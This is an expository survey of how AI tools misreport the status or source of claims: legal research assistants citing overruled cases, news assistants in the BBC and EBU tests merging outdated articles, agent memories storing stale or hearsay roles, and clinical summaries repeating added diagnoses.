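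Labels can also limit what a model reads. In one of the *HKJudge* tasks, language models extract charges, prison terms and fines only from sentences labeled as results. If a prosecutor asks for six years and the judge imposes four, a search of the whole judgment finds both numbers, while the result sentences should contain only the four-year term.

### Errors in legal research tools

Commercial products have made these mistakes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools that search a legal database and write an answer from the documents they find. They asked each tool 202 questions between March and May 2024. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points.

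The last two columns of the table come from the study's 2024 preprint and show how often each of two causes contributed to a hallucination. A single hallucination could have several causes.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations involving inapplicable authority | Hallucinations involving a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 | 38% | 28% |
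| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 34% | 49% |

These rates cover every kind of false statement, and the study gives no separate rate for confusing one voice with another. In each of these five examples from the study, Westlaw's tool named a real case but credited the court with a view it had rejected, overruled or never taken.

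| What the tool attributed to the court | Whose view it was |
|---|---|
| Players fully own the digital content they create in the game *Second Life* | The defendant, the game's maker, had announced this policy |
| A federal sentencing law is unconstitutional | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected it |
| Alaska law bars damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis without physical injury | The trial court held this, and the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed it |
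| A ban on running a grocery store in a building may be unenforceable | The trial court held this, and the appeal court reversed it |
| Using the interest on clients' trust accounts for charity is automatically a "taking" of property | A panel of the court held this, and a larger group of its judges overruled the panel |

The Alaska and grocery store cases show why appeal judgments are risky to summarize. The judges have to describe what the trial court decided before they can explain why it was wrong, so a model that summarizes only that description reports the opposite of the holding.

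The table doesn't show how common such errors were, since the researchers chose the examples to illustrate different problems. But better search would not have prevented these five, because the tool had already found the right case.

The overall rates are also a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers deliberately wrote difficult questions, including ones about overturned cases and disagreements between courts. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. That probably explains part of the gap between the two tools, though Westlaw's hallucination rate was about twice as high and its answers were only 60% longer.

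The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon after the tests, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older products. The examples still show which mistakes to look for, but the percentages are weak evidence about the tools on sale in December 2026.

### A minority opinion taken for the law

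*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers Canadian law. Three models answered 532 questions, either from court decisions that legal experts had selected or from documents that a search system found. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers against the documents with a version of FActScore. It marked 20% to 25% of claims as unsupported when the models had the experts' documents, and 23% to 29% when they had the search results.

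One unsupported claim came from Gemma 4-E4B, a small open model, in an answer about *Canada v. Vavilov*, the 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada set out how courts should review the decisions of government bodies. Gemma's answer presented the minority's opinion as the binding law. Checking who won the case would not have exposed the mistake, because the minority judges agreed with the majority on the outcome but disagreed on the legal framework.

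*Vavilov* is a single example, but the researchers also sorted two samples of 25 flagged claims each by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. One of Gemma's claims had two labels, so the Gemma column adds up to 26.

| What the researchers found | Gemma, experts' documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash, search results |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mistake: penalized introductory or connecting statements | 10 | 14 |
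| Judge's mistake: other | 1 | 1 |
| Non-binding text presented as binding law | 3 | 0 |
| Law misapplied | 3 | 3 |
| Rule made weaker or stronger | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong person, body or jurisdiction | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong document cited | 2 | 2 |
| Other real errors | 3 | 3 |

The judge was wrong in 11 of 26 cases for Gemma and 15 of 25 for Gemini. Many of these mistakes involved harmless sentences that no single document contained, such as a remark that results depend on the facts of each case. Allowing for false alarms, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8% to 29% of claims were hallucinations. The true rate is probably nearer the lower end, because the upper figure is correct only if every flagged claim was a real error, which was not true in their own samples.

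Several of the real errors were status errors. One answer turned a duty to do something "if requested" into an unconditional duty. Another changed "shall not" to "may not", which a reader could take to mean "might not". In the clearest attribution error, an answer assigned an applicant a responsibility that belonged to a government commission.

If the sample is typical, about 2% of Gemma's claims presented non-binding text as law (3/26 of the 20% the judge flagged). That estimate is based on only three cases and leaves out any errors the judge missed.

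The judge accepted a claim if any passage supported it, so a passage from a dissent counted as much as one from the majority. A model that copied a dissent accurately but presented it as the law could receive full marks, and its claim would never reach the hand-checked sample of flagged claims. The hand check therefore gives a better idea of how often the judge raised false alarms than of how often it missed claims that confused voices.

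Having people check everything would take a long time. In a separate part of the study, experts took over an hour per question, on average, to judge whether the documents the search systems found were relevant.

### Whether models notice a reversed ruling

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in statements they did not write, some of which are summaries of judgments. It has 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions, and three attorneys reviewed the answers.

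In one item, the Supreme Court of Korea held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make the decision. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, accepted as true a false summary in which the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning.

This is one answer from A.X 3.1 Light, the weakest of the 13 models tested, which scored 0.33 (macro-F1) on the items that test for hallucination. A model that gives every item the same answer would also score 0.33 on an even mix of true and false statements, so A.X 3.1 Light may have accepted this summary because it accepted nearly everything. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, scored 0.93 on the same items. These items also include invented citations and facts, so neither score measures how often a model overlooks a reversal.

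The stronger models had more trouble noticing what a summary had left out. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 on omissions, and the best score was 0.61. In the mortgage case, Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that correctly called the contract void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Every statement in such a summary can be right, but a reader who later finds the lower court's judgment would not know that the Supreme Court had rejected its reasoning.

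GPT-4o accepted a summary of the same case containing the opinion that it would be more balanced to treat the contract as voidable, meaning valid until someone cancels it. The Supreme Court had not taken that view, and readers of such a summary expect only the court's opinions.

A one-sided summary can be useful to the lawyer who requested it, but it could mislead a colleague who takes it for a neutral one. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 summarize 200 Swiss judgments from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side. Another model scored each summary from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what it omitted compared with a neutral summary from a law blog. The attorneys' versions scored about half a point higher than the judge's, which averaged 6.5. The difference is small, especially since the attorneys' prompts asked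 for arguments that supported their client.

### When the law has changed

A summary can attribute a ruling to the right court and still mislead if a later court or legislature has changed the law. In 2024, Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard applies to state restrictions on abortion. The US Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health* in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title.

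Magesh and colleagues give similar examples from Lexis+ AI. The tool described a California ruling on vehicle searches as good law while citing the case that had overruled it. It also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the judgment that had struck it down. In all three examples, a document the tool cited contained the correction, so these were status errors even if summaries are judged only on whether they are faithful to their sources.

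Sometimes the source is also out of date. In another answer, a tool relied on the description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* was still good law, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*. Even an accurate summary of that description would be wrong about current law. LexisNexis's citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol, so checking that case there would not have revealed the problem.

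Westlaw's citator puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. In one answer about Missouri law, Westlaw's AI tool stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then removed citations to red-flagged cases. If so, the filter made the error harder to trace by removing the citation that would have led readers to the red flag.

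Inapplicable authority contributed to between 23% and 38% of each tool's hallucinations, or roughly 6% to 8% of all questions. This category also includes sources from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, so the share due to outdated law alone is probably lower.

The correct answer can also change after a test. In one answer from Ask Practical Law AI, people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers three southern states. The researchers marked this wrong because, according to the article the tool cited, the Fifth Circuit's appeal court had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test. The tool's answer is now closer to the law, but it would still be an unfaithful summary of that article.

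*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests part of this problem. In one task, a model receives the text of a case and has to name the earlier case that the decision overruled. For example, *Hohn v. United States* (1998) overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945). Summarizing *House v. Mayo* is harder because the 1945 judgment can't mention the 1998 decision, so a model also needs the later case or a citator.

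Older law is sometimes the right law to report. A court deciding a dispute about events in 2015 may have to apply the statute as it stood that year. A summary should give the date of the rule it reports so that a lawyer can tell whether the rule applies.

### A rent that an amendment replaced

Contract abstraction means extracting the key terms of a contract into a short record. For a lease, these usually include the rent, the deposit and the end date. Property managers then work from the record instead of rereading the lease, which may run to dozens of pages and have several amendments.

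Suppose a company signed an office lease in January 2020. A first amendment in 2022 extended the lease, and a second, signed in October 2024, replaced the rent clause with effect from January 1, 2025.

| Term | Original lease | First amendment | Second amendment | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $4,000 | no change | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Deposit | $8,000 | no change | no change | $8,000 |
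| End date | December 2024 | December 2029 | no change | December 2029 |

In December 2026, a model produces this abstract: "Rent $4,000 a month. Deposit $8,000. Ends December 2029." All three terms appear in the file, but the rent is two years out of date. A company that budgeted from the abstract would be $14,400 short each year. A check that accepts support from any document in the file would accept the rent figure, because the original lease sets it at $4,000.

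Telling the model to use only the latest document wouldn't work either. The second amendment doesn't mention the deposit or the end date, so the abstract would omit both.

### Tracing each term to its latest text

A safer method is to trace each term separately:

1. Gather the lease and every amendment, and confirm that both parties signed each one.
2. Arrange them by the date each change takes effect.
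3. Start with the term in the original lease, and apply each later change to it in order.
4. Record the result with its clause, document and effective date.
5. Flag the term for a person if two documents conflict or one seems to be missing.

The effective date matters because an amendment can be signed months before it applies. An abstract written in November 2024 should have given the rent as $4,000 and noted that it would rise to $5,200 in January. Reporting $5,200 as the current rent that month would also have been a status error, because the increase had not yet taken effect.

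An amendment can change the effect of a clause without changing its wording. If a lease sets the rent at $20 per square foot a year, an amendment that adds a storeroom raises the total rent without mentioning rent. A search for later versions of the rent clause would miss that amendment, so the person or model tracing the rent also has to trace the terms used to calculate it.

A later court decision replaces an earlier one only if the later court has that authority, so a check on case law has to compare courts as well as dates. Westlaw's tool once reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described what employees must prove in certain retaliation claims as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, because it gave weight to older rulings from lower courts even though a more recent decision controlled.

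Published work on amended contracts describes the problem more than it measures it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes amendments as an added challenge for models that update master contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) comes closer to measuring the problem by testing whether models can find contradictions planted in contracts. One of its prompts calls for six places where a contract defines a key term in conflicting ways.

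Those contradictions are drafting faults, and the right response is to point them out. But the two rents in the example conflict by design, and the later one applies. A model could detect that $4,000 and $5,200 disagree and still put the wrong one in the abstract. There is a similar gap in evaluation for Canadian case law, where Zhao and colleagues note that they largely ignored when decisions were made and the authority of the courts that made them.

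A company that tests a lease abstraction tool should score the amended terms separately. Suppose an abstract has 40 terms, and amendments have replaced three of them. A tool that always copies the original lease would get 37 right and score 92.5%, despite getting every amended term wrong.

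## News answers with outdated facts and missing sources

An old news article usually stays online after its facts are outdated, with no later document attached to show what changed. An AI assistant answering a question about the news has to work out which articles are still accurate. It also has to keep track of who made each claim, since reporters often repeat what other people say.

In December 2024, the BBC ran a large test of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran an even larger one with the BBC in mid-2025. Both tests found outdated facts and misattributed claims, but their headline rates also include many other faults.

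### How articles of different dates get merged

An assistant with web search typically looks up articles and passes text from them to a language model, which writes a single answer using that text and what it learned in training. A reporter who writes "is" or "will" means as of the day of writing. If a model copies the verb into a later answer, it can change the claim, because the verb now refers to the later date.

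Suppose a newspaper publishes three reports about a port:

- Monday: "Dock workers will strike on Friday, their union said."
- Tuesday: "A strike would cost $2 million a day, according to the port's owner."
- Thursday: "The union has called off the strike after a new pay offer."

On Thursday evening, someone asks an assistant for the latest news. It answers, "Dock workers will strike on Friday after a new pay offer, costing the port $2 million a day." The strike has been canceled, but the answer presents it as upcoming. It also states the owner's estimate as fact and makes it seem that the offer that ended the dispute caused the strike. A link to Monday's report would make the answer look well supported.

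In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report on the larger test, Finland's public broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles published at different times, which was especially misleading when a story was still developing. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

### The BBC's test

The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. It normally blocks these companies' software from its website but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who knew the topics graded 362 answers. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, context and whether an answer separated opinion from fact (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

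The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the answers. Owen (2025) reports that the assistant had introduced a wrong statement, number or date in 19% of them. Old articles caused some of these errors. When the BBC asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022.

### The 22-broadcaster test

For the larger test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants 30 shared questions in 14 languages. They collected answers from the free versions between May 24 and June 10, 2025. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible."

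Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, opinion presented as fact, editorializing (adding a judgment that the source didn't contain) and context. For accuracy, a problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had a significant problem of some kind, and 81% had at least a minor one.

The table shows the share of answers with significant problems. Some of the figures are calculated from the published counts.

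| Problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotes | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Inaccurate quotes, among answers with quotes | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

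With quotes included, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. Outdated information was one of the most common kinds, but the EBU gives no count for it.

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant accuracy problems, not counting quotes. It accounted for more than half of all sourcing problems, and without it the overall rate of such problems would be 18% instead of 31%. The 31% covers only sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers with false information.

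### What "sourcing problem" covers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure, from a missing link to a claim credited to the wrong organization. Most are not attribution errors. The last column below is an interpretation.

| Failure | Example from the test | Attribution error? |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Gemini gave no source for an answer about wild boars | No, and the answer may be correct |
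| Irrelevant link | Perplexity listed an article about mumps in an answer about the Gulf of Mexico | No |
| Outdated link | Copilot cited a 2006 article about bird flu | No, but it can lead to a status error |
| Link doesn't support the claim | ChatGPT gave figures for Chinese exports that were in neither source | Not necessarily; the figures may be invented |
| Claim credited to the wrong organization | Gemini credited CBC News with views on the Los Angeles fires that CBC could find only in interviews with experts | Yes |

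About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. In 54%, Gemini credited information to a broadcaster wrongly or in a way that was impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE" with no link to RTVE. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. Some of the credits without links may have been right, so the 54% is not a rate of attribution errors.

The test's wording may have encouraged this habit. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have named the broadcaster because the prompt told it to use that broadcaster's sources. Few people begin a question with such an instruction, so Gemini's sourcing rate could be lower in ordinary use.

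Attribution errors also appear under other headings: a quote attributed to the wrong speaker counts as an inaccurate quote, and an opinion attributed to the wrong person counts under opinion and fact. For example, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported other people's criticism. As with the FRANK and TofuEval categories, adding up the columns wouldn't give a total for attribution errors.

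### Four cases

Each of these four answers repeats something that was once true or that somebody really said. They differ in what changed and where the wording came from.

| Answer | Time | Firmness | Holder | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" (Copilot, 2025) | 2006 became current | matches | matches | A BBC article from 2006 |
| Volodymyr Zelensky called the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT, 2025) | matches | matches | Minister Yulia Svyrydenko became Zelensky | An article that named the right speaker |
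| NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history" (Copilot, 2025) | matches | matches | Politician Alexandr Vondra became nobody | An interview with Vondra |
| Ismail Haniyeh is part of Hamas's leadership (ChatGPT, December 2024) | past became current | matches | matches | Unknown |

The vaccine answer contains a status error, and the minerals deal and NATO answers contain attribution errors. The NATO answer is also an example of claim laundering, which was common in the ReTold-2k news summaries.

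Haniyeh's case is harder to classify because Owen doesn't report whether ChatGPT found an older article or relied on its training. Haniyeh was assassinated in Iran in July 2024, five months before ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT used an article from before his death, it made a status error. If it relied on its training, the claim was still out of date, but there was no source whose status the answer could have changed.

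A similar error has a clearer cause. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU notes that a source ChatGPT cited had the correct information, so the error probably came from training. Developers need different fixes for the two errors. Checking the date of each article could prevent the vaccine error, but preventing the error about the pope requires a model that relies on a current page over its training data.

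Models can also present a settled fact as uncertain. Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility in an answer from May 2025, even though it cited a White House page with the correct information.

A small error in timing can make an answer unfair. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison before a British court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT reported that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during the appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought it unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

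### Broadcasters as graders

The broadcasters had a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A journalist may also object to wording that most readers would accept. For instance, the Dutch broadcaster NOS complained that ChatGPT had called some measures against climate change "positive" in an answer that relied mainly on NOS articles.

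But SVT is well placed to know whether it criticized Orbán, and journalists can spot misquotations of their own newsroom's work more easily than outsiders. The organizers hid the assistants' names from the graders, and project teams checked the evidence for every problem marked as significant. The documented cases are therefore more convincing than the exact percentages.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but chance alone would rarely move a rate more than about nine points from the average. Language may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported 53% and the BBC 37%, and both asked their questions in English. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions of its own, but differences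 in how strictly the broadcasters graded probably matter too. The EBU acknowledges that possibility and publishes no measure of agreement between graders.

The organizers based the 30 questions on real searches and picked topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, rather than trying to trick the assistants. Still, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With more questions like the World Cup one, the overall rate would have been much lower.

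Also, nobody asked journalists to answer the same questions under similar conditions and had other journalists grade their answers blind, so the 45% figure doesn't show how much worse the assistants were than people.

### Whether assistants have improved

The BBC took part in both tests, so its results give some idea of the trend. They cover 362 answers from the earlier test and 237 from the later one.

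| Significant problem in the BBC's answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall in accuracy problems is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three falls are probably real differences between the tests. They may not all come from better assistants. The organizers had to settle the later test's questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free ones in 2025, which may have hidden some progress. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

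All these results are now old. The free version of ChatGPT had already moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report in October 2025. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it appears not to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026. It also cited the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which found that 10% of people use chatbots for news.

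The EBU's report includes no replies from the four developers. It cites OpenAI research suggesting that models guess because training and evaluation reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. That might explain some confident answers about unsettled stories, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT attributed Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky when the article named her. Apple, whose products were not in either test, suspended its AI-written news notifications in January 2025 after one made it appear that the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, who was arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself.

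A newer test suggests that chatbots have become better at handling at least some false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results can't replace the 2025 figures, because rejecting a known falsehood is a different task from noticing that a true report has gone out of date. They also don't show whether search summaries have improved, because the EBU had left out Google's summaries, which often didn't appear for its questions.

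## What happens when summaries are reused

If a summary drops a hedge, a date or a name, later readers who have only that summary can't restore it. Software that keeps only the minutes of a meeting can't check a doubtful line against the recording, as a colleague could. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, often work from summaries of their own earlier conversations. Models that summarize hospital records may soon read many notes that other models wrote.

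### Why a lost detail stays lost

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, gives a short argument for this. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose that in one meeting Ben says the team might move to Contoso, and in another the team votes to move. A model summarizes each meeting as "The team is moving to Contoso." Even a very capable reader who later wants to know whether the decision is final can't tell from that sentence which meeting it summarizes.

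A longer summary lowers the risk, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that handles a lot of text eventually has to condense its summary again. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round starts from the previous round's output, so it can only lose more information.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the agent will need later. The alternative is to store the full history and let the agent search it when a question comes up. But an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to search. For example, an agent that reads "The team is moving to Contoso" in a summary can't tell that Ben said "might".

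Summaries lose some details more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave an agent 269 instructions before it condensed its history. According to an LLM judge, the next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about features to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These are omissions, not status errors, but they show why some losses are permanent. An agent can often work out a forgotten feature from the code it has already written, but it can't learn from that code that the user said not to touch the payment page.

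### A role that lapsed

Products such as mem0 and LangMem give agents a memory that lasts between conversations. A language model extracts short, standalone facts from each conversation, and the agent retrieves the relevant ones later.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what happens when one of these facts goes out of date. In invented work sessions, someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, but she later has only viewer access. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses the stored facts to decide whether to grant her requests.

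| Where the correction appears | What both products stored | Wrongly granted, mem0 | Wrongly granted, LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session | The promotion was reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Nowhere in the session | Alice was promoted to admin | 69% | 75% |

Each percentage covers only 16 requests, so 69% and 75% differ by a single request. The results also depend on which requests Kwon included. In related tests, agents granted whatever an admin could do and refused only requests that needed the higher "owner" level. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents make this mistake in real use.

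The stored facts mentioned time, but not in a way that helped. mem0 wrote that the promotion happened "around June 19, 2026", which doesn't show when anyone last confirmed it. It also wrote that Alice "is now handling deploys", where "now" refers to the day of writing. LangMem wrote "last week", which means a different week depending on when the agent reads it.

Neither product misreported the session. The correction happened somewhere neither had access to, so even a perfect summarizer would have missed it. A fact such as "On June 19, a colleague said that Alice had become an admin" might still have led the agent to check. Kwon acknowledges that the test's design determines what counts as "unauthorized", since some organizations may want an agent to rely on stored roles.

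### Firm wording mattered more than the source

Kwon also put different versions of the false claim straight into the agent's prompt, without a memory product. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
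| The same, according to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, according to the system of record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin, but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only to Haiku, while most hedges made a large difference to every model. The exception was "reportedly". Among the three agents whose reasons were examined more closely, GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored the word in all 19 of their approvals. Sonnet mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 but granted access anyway.

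The agent had only this one sentence to go on, and "according to the system of record" is a good reason to believe it, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore sources. It is more worrying that "a user states" lowered the agents' confidence so little. Stronger models may handle hearsay better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, compared with 37% for Sonnet 4.6.

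### Other people's claims stored as the user's

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or decision. In the other, it comes only from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Each model wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real products.

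In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some outside claims as the user's own facts or decisions. For example, it could record an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, much as a meeting summary can report Ben's proposal as the team's plan. In the remaining combination, the model avoided this error only because it stored no outside claims.

On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the outside claims in this way, stored 8.2% with their status intact and left out the other 74.0%. The 17.8% looks low mainly because the models stored so few of the claims, and they upgraded more than two thirds of those they did store.

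These conversations were written to provoke the error, and ordinary text may cause it less often. In a second paper, *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon sorted faulty memories by what had gone wrong. Of the 20 from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit. Of the 29 from real business emails, only two had, and the other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. Kwon alone labeled the emails, and the samples are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company should look at its own data before buying a tool for this one problem.

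In one hearsay case, mem0 was given "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". It left out that this was a rumor and added a date that nobody had mentioned.

### Which wordings survive

If a system has to compress its notes, it may help to write doubt in a form that compression tends to keep. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this with 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling. Each claim came with a source and a degree of certainty, written either in brackets or on labeled lines. A model condensed each claim and some unrelated notes into at most 25 words or, in a harder version, 12. The same model then saw only the condensed text and judged whether it stated the claim as fact, stated it as uncertain or left it out.

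Kwon later added four more forms. The table shows how often the condensed text still presented the claim as uncertain. The examples are invented. All the figures except those for brackets and labeled lines are calculated from the published differences.

| Form | Example | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Contoso is cheaper (per Ben; unconfirmed). | 14% | 41% |
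| Brackets and a filler sentence | Contoso is cheaper (per Ben; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | 15% | 31% |
| Separate lines | Contoso is cheaper / from Ben / unconfirmed | 21% | 43% |
| No brackets | Contoso is cheaper. Per Ben; unconfirmed. | 21% | 54% |
| Labeled lines | Contoso is cheaper / SOURCE: Ben / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | 30% | 56% |
| Full sentences | Contoso is cheaper. This came from Ben. It is unconfirmed. | 34% | 54% |

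Labeled lines beat brackets by about 15 points on both models. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and repeated the comparison on Haiku, where labels again beat brackets, 28.6% to 13.1%. Extra length did not help on either model. Full sentences did about as well as labels. On Haiku most of the gain came from the fuller wording, while on Sonnet nearly all of it came from removing the brackets. Anyone choosing a format should therefore test it on the model they plan to use.

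The models dropped many claims entirely, so not every loss in this test was a status error. With the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the labeled claims and 52% of the bracketed ones. Storing a claim as plain fact is more dangerous, and this happened to 11% of the labeled claims and 28% of the bracketed ones.

Labels did worst when sources disagreed. If sales says that Helsinki owns an account but the account plan lists Berlin, a single "source" line has to include both, and the model tends to shorten it. The benefit was also small when the model had more space, so labels may add little to a full-page summary. The judging seems reasonably sound, because Kwon checked 50 results by hand without knowing which form had produced them and agreed with the model on 43.

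### Unconfirmed diagnoses carried forward

Long before AI, medical records lost uncertainty when they were reused. *Coding rules for uncertain and “ruled out” diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* describes one way this happens. Under the ICD-10 manual, coders must record a patient's main condition as established if it is still only "suspected" when care ends and there is no further information. "Suspected acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) is then coded as "acute cholecystitis", and anyone who reads only the code sees a firm diagnosis.

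Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a model repeats a doubtful diagnosis that another model has put in the record. They used records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of AI notes, and worked in four steps:

1. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, rephrased a passage in a note without changing its meaning.
2. It then made a second version that added a diagnosis missing from the record, worded as a possibility.
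3. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, summarized the hospital stay twice, once from each version of the record.
4. An LLM judge looked for the diagnosis in both summaries, and the researchers counted the cases where only the second one mentioned it.

The added diagnosis carried over into the summary in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. These rates come from roughly 175 and 250 pairs of summaries, not all 300 admissions, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

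The diagnosis almost always stayed a possibility, and no model turned it into a confirmed one in more than 0.6% of pairs. Scores for the summary's overall quality didn't change detectably either, so a hospital that monitors only those scores would not notice the problem.

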